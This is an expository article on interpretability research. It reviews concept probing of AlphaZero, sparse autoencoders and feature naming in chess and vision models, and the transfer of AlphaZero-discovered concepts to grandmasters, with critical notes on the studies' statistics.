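Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a linear combination of concepts that human experts had written into Stockfish to the output of the program's neural network. They report that it explained less than half of the variation, although the contributions they list for individual concepts add up to about three quarters. On either figure, the concepts leave a large part of the network's evaluation unexplained.

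### Learning chess in a different order from people

The study also compared AlphaZero's opening moves during training with five centuries of recorded human games. Entropy can summarise a player's opening preferences by measuring how evenly their choices are spread. An entropy of *n* bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among 2<sup>n</sup> moves.

AlphaZero began with nearly equal probabilities for all 20 legal first moves, an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the average over several runs was 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Human first moves instead became more varied over time. In games from 1400 to 1800, players nearly always advanced the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was only 0.33 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century, the entropy in top-level play had reached 1.87 bits, or nearly four moves.

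McGrath and colleagues are cautious about why the human and AlphaZero records differ. People and neural networks may learn differently, but the human games also show the collective knowledge of relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's record follows one player from its first random moves.

Much of AlphaZero's opening knowledge appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. It adopted the king's pawn opening within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of its training. The combined probability of Black's four most popular replies to that opening grew from 20%, the share expected by chance, to 80%. Many concepts became readable during the same period. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed the concepts to recognise good openings, but a general improvement in play could have produced both changes.

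Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, assessed the same period without having seen the other results. He compared games between copies of AlphaZero from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. The earliest copy valued pieces only crudely and lost all 100 games against the next one. The copy from 64,000 steps handled king safety better than the one from 32,000. The last copy was better still at predicting which attacks would succeed, so it could accept sacrifices and then defend. His assessment agrees with the value regression, in which material came before king safety.

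The order in which AlphaZero learned broad concepts did not determine which openings it preferred. In the Ruy Lopez, where White's bishop attacks a black knight, Black's two main replies are a pawn move (3…a6) and a knight move (3…Nf6, the Berlin defence). Many experts consider them equally good, but in each of four training runs AlphaZero came to strongly prefer one or the other.

| Training run | Probability of 3…a6 | Probability of 3…Nf6 |
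|---|---|---|
| First | 89.2% | 5.5% |
| Second | 2.0% | 92.8% |
| Third | 4.6% | 88.9% |
| Fourth | 85.8% | 7.7% |

If AlphaZero's preferences vary this much when only its random initialization changes, a single training run is weak evidence of how a network must learn chess.

### How much the probes leave unexplained

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed score above which a network counts as representing a concept. Their claim to have found many human concepts therefore depends on how much accuracy a reader requires. An *r*² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation in the labels unexplained, and the typical error is half as large as the labels' typical spread. A simpler concept might score higher only because it can mostly be predicted from the raw input, so the improvement over the raw input's score is often more informative than the score itself.

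The penalty on the probe's weights adds another uncertainty, because it favours concepts that depend on a few activations and may miss one that the network spreads over thousands. A more flexible probe would miss fewer concepts, but it could compute more of a concept itself instead of reading it from the activations.

Some labels are also subjective, such as Stockfish's hand-written score for king safety. Pálsson and Björnsson found that this score contributed less than a quarter as much to explaining the evaluations of Stockfish's own neural network as to explaining those of its hand-written function. Yet the network's evaluations of attacks on the king were more realistic, while the hand-written function often exaggerated the danger of an immediate attack by a rook or queen. The network evidently took account of king safety, but not as the code defined it. A low score for AlphaZero on the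 same concept could likewise mean either that it ignores king safety or that it accounts for it differently.

Another choice was to use only positions from human games. AlphaZero might never reach these positions when playing itself, and human concepts are well suited to describing them. Lomasov and colleagues tested their probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The best probe's accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% on standard positions to 72%. They attribute the drop to memorised patterns in the network, but the probe was trained only on standard positions, which could explain some of the drop.

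Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen skill level, holds chess concepts without always acting on them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts had an average accuracy of about 96%, which hardly changed with the skill setting. On the same kind of positions, the share of best moves rose from 14% at the lowest ratings to 89% at the highest.

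McGrath and colleagues describe their findings as correlations. Changing a concept inside AlphaZero to see whether AlphaZero plays a different move would be a stronger test, but it is hard to change one chess concept without disturbing others.

*Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, welcomes the study but raises the concern that the approach will be hard to extend to fuzzier subjects because the concepts must be programmed. Chess has had engines with hand-written evaluation functions for decades, but few other fields have a ready-made list of their concepts in code.

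The probes leave the most unexplained in the second half of the network. Most concepts stop becoming easier to read from the activations around block 10, but ten more blocks change those activations before AlphaZero produces a move. The probes cannot detect anything these blocks compute that is not among the 209 concepts. McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt to find such computations without labels, using matrix factorisation, but could not explain most of what it picked out in the later blocks.

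## Discovering directions first and naming them afterwards

Besides probing for listed concepts, McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations without using labels. In this kind of search, an algorithm looks for directions that recur in the activations, and researchers then ask whether people have a name for them. Directions found this way are called discovered features.

### Matrix factorisation on AlphaZero

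After a block, each square has 256 activations, none of them negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates them as a sum of a few fixed lists, called factors, each multiplied by a weight of zero or more. If each square had only three activations and the factors were (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), a square with the activations (4, 3, 5) would get the weights 2 and 3, because 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 3, 5).

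McGrath and colleagues fitted the factors on 10,000 positions, or 640,000 squares, by minimising

‖Z − ΩF‖², with Ω ≥ 0 and F ≥ 0

*Z* has one row of activations for every square, *F* holds the factors and Ω holds the weights. Each of the twenty blocks had 36 factors, which made 720 to name. To name a factor, the researchers drew its weights on the board for 50 random positions and looked for a pattern.

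Some factors were easy to interpret. One in the first block marked diagonal moves towards the upper right, but only up to three squares. The network's convolutions pass information only between neighbouring squares, so computing a long bishop move takes several blocks. This partly explains why probes for threats improved gradually over the early blocks. A factor in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which is useful for judging exchanges. Another appeared to mark good moves for the side to play, such as the capture of an undefended queen.

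Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. The number of factors may have been wrong, or the factors may be too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier blocks. Drawing the weights on the board also assumes that the numbers for a square still describe that square, which the architecture encourages but does not enforce. McGrath and colleagues consider their interpretations of even the readable factors unconfirmed until someone tests them quantitatively, ideally by changing the input.

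A second analysis, which measured how single units varied with the pieces on the board in 1.4 million grandmaster positions, shows how a plausible name can be wrong. One first-layer unit varied with rooks in the corners, although it receives information only from the squares around e4. The pattern it detects occurs mostly in certain openings, when the rooks have not yet moved. A name can also fit a unit in one block but not in later ones. Another unit responded to an enemy bishop in the centre in early blocks, then to an enemy pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3 attacking that square.

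### How a sparse autoencoder works

With 36 factors for 256 channels, the factorisation compresses the activations. If a layer stores more features than it has units, a researcher needs the opposite: a dictionary with more directions than units, only a few of which are active for any input. A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from them:

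f = ReLU(W<sub>e</sub>(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W<sub>d</sub>f + b

The columns of *W*<sub>d</sub> are the dictionary's directions, and *b* and *c* are constants. In the simplest version, training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f<sub>i</sub>

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the price.

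The earlier example of three features in two dimensions can serve as a small sparse autoencoder. Its dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the encoder uses the same numbers as weights. For the activation vector (2, 0), the encoder gives strengths of 2, 0 and 0, as before, and the decoder returns the original vector, 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0).

The three directions add up to zero, so the strengths 3, 1 and 1 rebuild (2, 0) exactly, as do 2, 0 and 0. Reconstruction alone therefore can't distinguish between the two sets. The sparsity term favors 2, 0 and 0 because those strengths add up to 2 rather than 5.

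The penalty also makes training underestimate feature strengths slightly, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose λ = 0.2 and a feature's true strength is 2. Estimating it as 2 gives a loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, while estimating it as 1.9 gives a lower loss of 0.1² + 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.39. One remedy is to drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest strengths. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) instead replaces *f*<sub>i</sub> in the penalty with *f*<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup> and lowers *p* from 1 to 0.2 during training. At first, the penalty on a strength of 4 is four times the penalty on a strength of 1. By the end it is only 1.3 times as large, so the total penalty is close to a count of the active features.

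Like superposition itself, the tiny autoencoder works only if features rarely occur together. If the first two features are both present with strength 2, the activation vector is (1, 1.73), and the encoder gives strengths of 1, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 2 and 0.

Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained one with 8,192 directions on a layer of 768 channels, and it reproduced 99.8% of the variation in the activations. Training produces a numbered list of unnamed directions.

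### Finding a name and testing it

Sharma studied a classifier that identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, and named features by looking at the 50 image patches that activated each one most strongly. Feature 3807 responded mainly to the windows of business jets and feature 6392 to the windows of commercial airliners. Other features were harder to name, such as feature 2545, which responded mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to the area around the engine, and whose top patches all came from the Boeing 737. "Landing gear" would be a poor name for it, and so would "Boeing 737", which leaves out the parts of the aircraft it responds to.

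Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate this step by using CLIP to match pictures with text labels. They applied their method to units, but it works for discovered features too:

1. Collect the pictures that activate the unit most strongly, about 30 for an ImageNet classifier, and crop each to the part that mattered.
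2. Convert the crops into CLIP vectors and average them.
3. Compare the average with the vectors for a list of text labels, subtracting its similarity to an empty text.
4. Assign the closest label, or none if no label beats the empty text.

In a ResNet50 classifier, some units that mattered for the class "ox" matched no label on the list. Their pictures showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which often appear alongside oxen in the training data. To test whether these associations affected the output, the researchers generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox. The network ranked "ox" among its five most likely classes for more than half of these pictures.

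The labels worked less well in a test on a skin-cancer classifier. Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 units in one layer because they matched irrelevant concepts such as rulers, plasters and red skin. Accuracy on melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8% on pictures without such artefacts. But adding a red tint still cut accuracy on other pictures by more than 20%. Either the labelling missed some units that respond to redness, or the network also represents redness in a way that can't be seen in any single unit.

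A language model can also write the description. This worked fairly well for the language-model units that Tigges and colleagues studied. It has worked less well in chess, where *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models struggle to describe features reliably, even when given the position and the active squares.

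To test a name, a researcher turns it into a rule and checks the rule on inputs that played no part in choosing the name. Precision is the share of the feature's activations for which the rule holds. Recall is the share of cases satisfying the rule in which the feature is active. Suppose a feature named "knight on f3" is active in 100 positions, 95 of which have a knight there, and the test set contains 500 such positions. Its precision is 95%, but its recall is only 19%. F1 combines the two:

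F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For this feature, F1 is 0.32. Inspecting only the strongest activations would have shown a nearly perfect knight detector.

### Dictionaries for vision models

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a feature without naming it, by measuring how closely the pictures that activate it resemble one another. A separate vision network measures the similarity of every pair of pictures. The score is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both pictures activate the feature. A score near 1 means the feature responds to one kind of picture.

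People largely agreed with the score. In 1,000 questions, they compared the 16 top pictures for each of two features or units and chose the set that seemed more focused on one thing. The majority's choice matched the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by more than 0.8.

The researchers trained dictionaries on five layers of CLIP's image network. The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01. When a dictionary had no more features than the layer had units, its best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. When it had 64 times as many features as the layer had units, its best feature scored 1.00.

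Part of this gap comes from the measure, which rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. A unit with both positive and negative activations therefore gives a middling weight to most pictures, and pairs of unrelated pictures dominate its average, even if its strongest pictures all show parrots. A sparse feature is at zero for most pictures, so they get no weight. The measure would also give a perfect score to a feature that responds only to two nearly identical pictures.

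The typical feature's score rose as the dictionary grew to four times the width of the layer, then fell. Allowing fewer active features per picture made each feature more focused but lost information. With one active feature, the dictionary explained 31.3% of the variation in the activations, compared with 66.8% with twenty and 74.9% with fifty.

The same study tested whether a feature's top pictures predict its effect on the output. The researchers inserted a dictionary into LLaVA, a language model that receives pictures through CLIP, and asked it to describe a blank white picture in one word while they held one feature at a high value. They did this for 1,000 features. On average, CLIP's similarity between the answer and the feature's top pictures rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of pictures and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the features usually pushed the answer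 towards what their pictures showed.

Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, use the dictionary's directions as ready-made CAVs. They built collages of four small pictures, each from a different class such as "ship" or "frog", so that they knew which concepts were present. They took two collages that differed in one or more pictures and swapped the corresponding features between their activation vectors. The similarity of the two vectors typically stayed within 10% of its original value, as it should after a correct swap.

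However, a swap that changed nothing would pass that test perfectly. In a more informative second experiment, removing shared concepts from one collage lowered its cosine similarity to the other in 91–95% of pairs. But each class had only one picture, so the features needed to recognise only one particular ship rather than ships in general.

### Board games as an answer key

Karvonen and colleagues graded sparse autoencoders using board games, because the position of every piece is known, whereas nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a photograph. They studied two small language models, one trained on the move records of 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. Neither model's training data included board positions, but earlier work with probes had found the positions of the pieces in their activations.

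The researchers trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game and scored them in two ways. For coverage, they found the single feature that best detects each fact of the form "there is a white knight on f3", then averaged the F1 scores over all 768 such facts in chess or 128 in Othello. For board reconstruction, which combines features, they used 1,000 games to find features that are at least 95% precise for some fact, then used those features to rebuild the positions in 1,000 other games.

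| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for random weights show that the dictionaries picked up something the models had learned. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that the dictionaries divide the information differently from the way people do. Suppose two features each detect 40% of the knights on f3, in different kinds of position, with no false positives. Neither feature alone represents "knight on f3", and each has an F1 of only 0.57. Together they detect 80% of the knights and have an F1 of 0.89.

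The probes did better on both measures, so the dictionaries lost information that the layer contained. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on the same labels used for scoring. Still, a probe is the better choice here for a researcher who already knows which concept to look for. Researchers disagree about whether the same holds for large language models.

Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features scored about equally on the usual measures, which are the number of active features and how well the model still works with the reconstructed activations. But the larger dictionaries scored higher on coverage and reconstruction when checked against the answer key. The dictionaries also found tactical features, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board.

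Results from board games may not carry over to language. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the number of active features in a 128-dimensional Othello model sometimes approached 128. It compares this with earlier work on language models, which found 10–20 active features for a 512-dimensional layer. Many facts about a board are true at once, but dictionary learning works best when most features are inactive.

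### The Leela Chess Zero decomposition

Lin and colleagues applied the approach to BT4, a far stronger player from the Leela Chess Zero project. BT4 is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. Without search, it solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

They decomposed the calculations inside each layer instead of the activations between layers. Each transformer layer has an attention part and a part that processes every square separately. For the second part they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the part's output from its input. For attention they used Lorsa, whose features each carry a single number from some squares to another, so a researcher can see which squares the information came from.

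Each part of each layer has 16,384 features, 30 of which are active on any given square. The whole network has about 490,000 features. They explain more than 60% of the variation in the output of every part, and they explain the least for attention in the middle layers.

Three chess players rated a sample of features and units from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were, without knowing which were which. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's own units 2.05. In this network, single units look much less readable than Cammarata's estimate for a language model would suggest.

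The researchers also wrote rules for 21 features and measured how well each rule matched the activations. These are some of the results.

| Name | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| Enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square the preferred move goes to | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Square the preferred move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
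| Enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Simple names fit almost perfectly and tactical ones less well. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to rules that are too coarse, because the dictionary splits a human concept into several narrower features that each cover some of the cases. That is plausible, but it means nobody has found the right names for those features yet. A feature that is active for 1.7% of starting squares responds to something more specific than a starting square. Lin and colleagues also chose which features to list and calculated the figures on training data, so the table doesn't show how many of the 490,000 features have a name that would still fit on new positions.

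The best evidence for the names comes from changing the features. In one position, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and rated another move slightly higher. A feature in the first layer detects the player's own pawns. When the researchers removed its activation on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%, close to the 91.7% they got by taking the actual pawn off g2.

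A second feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. Copying its activation onto h7, which no rook defended, reduced the probability of the checkmate to 9.3%, as expected if the capture were no longer safe. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 had given too much weight to defence in this position. Detailed tests like these provide convincing evidence about particular features, but they cover very few features.

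Across many positions, the researchers compared the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's two top-ranked moves. The two sets overlapped by 7.05% on average, compared with 0.17% for randomly chosen features, so the network evaluates competing moves largely separately. In later layers, the influence became concentrated on the squares where a move starts and ends. This may help explain why general chess concepts become harder to read in the late layers of other chess networks. But BT4's output layer calculates each move's score from those two squares, so the pattern could be specific to its architecture.

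### What each route misses

Labels chosen in advance miss concepts that researchers don't think to include. No sensible list of concepts for recognising an ox, for example, would have included palm trees. The wording of a label also matters, as the probes on OthelloGPT showed. Karvonen and colleagues found that readable dictionary features tended to represent the board from the point of view of the player to move, so researchers didn't have to guess that perspective.

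However, a probe's mistakes are easier to notice, because each prediction can be checked against a label. Discovered features don't come with labels, so it is harder to notice when a name is too broad, as with the starting squares, or describes only the most common part of a mixture, as with the landing gear. A dictionary can also leave out a concept that the layer clearly contains.

It therefore makes sense to use a dictionary to propose concepts and labelled data to test them, as Karvonen and colleagues did with separate sets of games. But some features match no rule anyone can write, such as most of the factors in AlphaZero's later blocks. These could be products of the decomposition or concepts that people don't yet have. We can't find out which by improving the labels, but we might by testing whether the concept can be taught to someone else, as Schut and colleagues did.

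## Concepts from AlphaZero that grandmasters had to be taught

A direction in a network that matches no label may represent an idea that people lack, or it may represent nothing. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two cases by teaching such directions to a weaker network and then to some of the world's best chess players. They describe this work in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of their 2023 paper.

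"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" represents knowledge as two overlapping circles, *H* for human knowledge and *M* for machine knowledge. The overlap, *M* ∩ *H*, is shared knowledge, such as the value of a queen. The remaining parts are *H* − *M*, which only people know, and *M* − *H*, which only the machine knows. The paper's example of machine-only knowledge is move 37 by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. A search that starts from human labels can find only concepts in the overlap.

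Schut and colleagues count as machine-only both ideas that people don't have and new ways of reasoning with ideas that they do have. Under this broad definition, a queen sacrifice could qualify if it occurs in a position where no person would consider one, even though every chess player knows about queen sacrifices.

### Finding a direction in a plan

Schut and colleagues looked for "dynamic" concepts, which are the reasons behind a plan that takes several moves, rather than concepts visible in a single position, such as whether a pawn is pinned. For a given starting position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's tree search selected and a line it rejected, meaning one with a lower estimated value or fewer visits. They ran the network on every position in both lines and recorded the activations of one layer.

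If AlphaZero prefers a line because it increases some concept, the activations in that line should extend further along the concept's direction than those in the rejected line. The search for the direction *v* is therefore an optimisation problem:

min ‖v‖<sub>1</sub> such that v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for all t ≤ T

Here *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> and *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> are the activation vectors after *t* moves of the preferred and the rejected line, and *T* is the length of the lines. McGrath and colleagues also used ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub>, the sum of absolute weights, to keep their probes sparse. Minimising it here reflects the idea that a concept contains nothing irrelevant.

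An invented layer with three units shows how this works.

| Position | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| After two moves | (4, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 1, −1) |

As printed, the problem has a useless solution, a vector of zeros, which satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum. To work, the problem needs a margin, such as requiring the preferred line to score at least 1 higher at every step. With that margin, the solution is (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only unit 1. Unit 3 can't explain the choice because it is higher in the preferred line after one move but lower after two, and unit 2 makes no difference until the second move.

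AlphaZero may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. In that case the inequality is reversed. If the two lines have similar values and visit counts, the choice between them was probably arbitrary, so the researchers left such pairs out.

A single pair of lines puts only a few constraints on a vector with 16,384 weights, so many directions satisfy them by chance. To narrow the choice, Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branch off after the first move, the second move and so on, and required the preferred line to score higher than all of them.

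Even so, a direction could satisfy most of the constraints just by representing AlphaZero's estimate of who is winning, which should be higher along almost any line it prefers. Such a direction wouldn't explain any plan. The researchers also acknowledge that a plan may serve several concepts at once, and the method would then mix them into one vector.

An experiment with the open-source Leela Chess Zero suggests that no single direction accounts for most of its choices. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on pairs of better and worse lines, then used a linear probe on its features to tell the two kinds apart. The probe's F1 score was 0.58, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. The difference between good and bad lines may vary by position, which would justify fitting a new vector for each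 plan. The low score could also mean that the autoencoder lost the relevant information.

### Comparing the ranks of two sets of games

To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they calculated the rank of each set of activation vectors. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to build every vector in the set. If all the vectors lie in a plane, the rank is 2, however many units the layer has.

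| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19, the last in the network's main body | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 23, which leads to the policy | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5%. The researchers searched layers 19 and 23, where this difference was clearest. Human concepts may also be less common in late layers, since Lomasov and colleagues found them harder to read there in another chess network.

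Schut and colleagues take the difference as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones. Because the ranks of the inputs are almost equal, they rule out one alternative explanation, that AlphaZero's positions are simply more varied. But sets of inputs with equal rank can have different ranks after a non-linear step. For example, if a layer turns a number *x* into the two activations ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(*x* − 2), the inputs 1 and 2 become (1, 0) and (2, 0), which have rank 1. The inputs 1 and 3 become (1, 0) and (3, 1), which have rank 2, even though replacing 2 with 3 adds no new concept.

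The rank also counts a direction fully even if the activations barely vary along it, and it doesn't show whether the extra directions help AlphaZero win. It doesn't measure what grandmasters know, either. Both sets of positions go through AlphaZero's network, so the comparison would miss any idea a grandmaster has that the network doesn't represent. It would also miss an idea that the grandmaster understands but had no occasion to play. The comparison is a sensible reason to search one layer before another, but without the later tests it is weak evidence that machine-only concepts exist.

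### Teaching a weaker network

The candidate concepts came from positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, which corresponds to scoring about 61% against the weaker one. Differences between versions this strong tend to involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each candidate vector, Schut and colleagues then searched for prototypes, other positions where the preferred line scores higher along that vector than a rejected one. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king, and most players would capture a pawn on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

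They used the prototypes to test whether a concept is teachable:

1. Choose a student, an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that plays reasonable chess but doesn't know the concept. They took the latest checkpoint that chose the same top move as the finished network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
2. Divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set.
3. Train the student network to match the finished network's policy on the training set.
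4. Measure how often the two networks choose the same top move on the test set.

The loss in step 3 is

loss = Σ<sub>i</sub> KL(π<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>), π<sub>s</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>))

where π<sub>t</sub> and π<sub>s</sub> are the policies of the finished network and the student, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. According to the article, the figure is this high because of the rule for choosing a student in step 1, not because the student failed to learn those concepts.

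As a control, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the concept's test positions than students trained on its prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the concept as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of ordinary self-play. Because the test positions were new, the student can't have memorised the answers.

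However, students trained on prototypes also did better than the control students on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be good teaching material in general, perhaps because they come from positions on which strong players disagree. Training a student on one concept's prototypes and testing it on another's would have shown how much of the gain was specific to the concept.

### Comparing a concept with human games

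The second filter asks whether a vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. For each set of games, the researchers calculated a basis for layer 19, a list of perpendicular directions from which its activation vectors can be built. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from the first *k* directions on each list. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

novelty = min<sub>β</sub> ‖v − Σ β<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub><sup>h</sup>‖² − min<sub>γ</sub> ‖v − Σ γ<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup>‖²

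The directions *u*<sup>h</sup> come from human games and *u*<sup>a</sup> from AlphaZero's, and both sums run up to *k*. Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the first human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's first direction is (0.8, 0.6). The multiple of the human direction closest to *v* is (0.6, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.64. The closest multiple of AlphaZero's direction leaves about 0.08, so the novelty score for *k* = 1 is the difference, 0.56. Using the same *k* for both prevents the set with the higher rank from fitting *v* better just because it has more directions. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every *k* the researchers tried.

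This removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

The filter is somewhat biased towards classifying concepts as new, because the concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games, though it still rejected more than a quarter of them. Running the same search on human games and counting how many vectors passed would give a better estimate of this bias.

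### Four grandmasters, three phases

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach four grandmasters the surviving concepts. All four were current or former world champions of some kind and in the top 0.004% of ranked players. Each saw three or four concepts that no other player saw, usually with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The puzzles were prototypes, and nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

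In the first phase, the players looked for the best continuation in each position. In the second, they studied the same positions alongside the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. The puzzles were split at random between the first and third phases. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's solution.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Reported gain |
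|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6% |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | |

The first three gains are differences in percentage points. Calculated the same way, the fourth would be about 9 points, from 6 of 16 (37.5%) to 7 of 15 (46.7%). The reported 6% matches one extra puzzle out of 16. In total, the players went from 25% correct to 47%. The fourth player solved one more puzzle than before, and the first player solved five more, which is almost half of the total gain.

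### A concept that one grandmaster learned

The article describes one concept in detail. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of its four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the third.

In one of the first-phase puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, following the usual advice to bring out pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 first, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The detour only moves a black pawn by one square, but that weakens the black king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight, worth six together. White stands better after this exchange only because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be lost.

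In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. One continuation leads to a pawn sacrifice on b4, in front of White's king. The sacrifice opens lines at a bad moment for Black, but White gives up material and king safety. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the queen move useful but said that preparing the advance to b4 "is not natural".

It isn't obvious what makes these two plans one concept. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, a description that they admit may be incomplete and that would fit a great many chess plans. They also graphed how the vector relates to known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links help relate the concept to familiar ideas, but they don't show what is new about it.

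Results for single concepts also depend heavily on luck. A player who solves a quarter of such puzzles, the average rate before the lesson, and learns nothing still has about an 8% chance of solving none of four before the lesson and at least two of four after it. Among 13 concepts, this should happen about once.

Players showed no change on three concepts and did worse on two after studying AlphaZero's lines. With four puzzles in each phase, a player who learned nothing would do worse about a third of the time. Schut and colleagues suggest that some concepts may be hard to teach, that some puzzles were harder than others and that players may have overthought their answers. Four puzzles are too few to tell which of these explanations applied.

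### How much the grandmasters' gain proves

Taken together, the 13 concepts give better evidence. Scores rose on eight and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it should be at least 0.3, which puts the gain fewer than three standard errors above zero. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, though not an extremely unlikely one.

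A real gain may have causes other than learning the concepts. The grandmasters had no control, unlike the student network, which was compared with one trained on random positions. By the third phase the grandmasters had worked through 12 to 16 unusual positions and had learned from the solutions that the answer was often a quiet, counterintuitive move. A player who distrusted the natural move would do better on the new puzzles without having grasped any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that players at this level already look for such moves routinely. That is reasonable, but the first grandmaster's score of 0 out of 12 suggests that this habit was not enough to find the moves in these puzzles.

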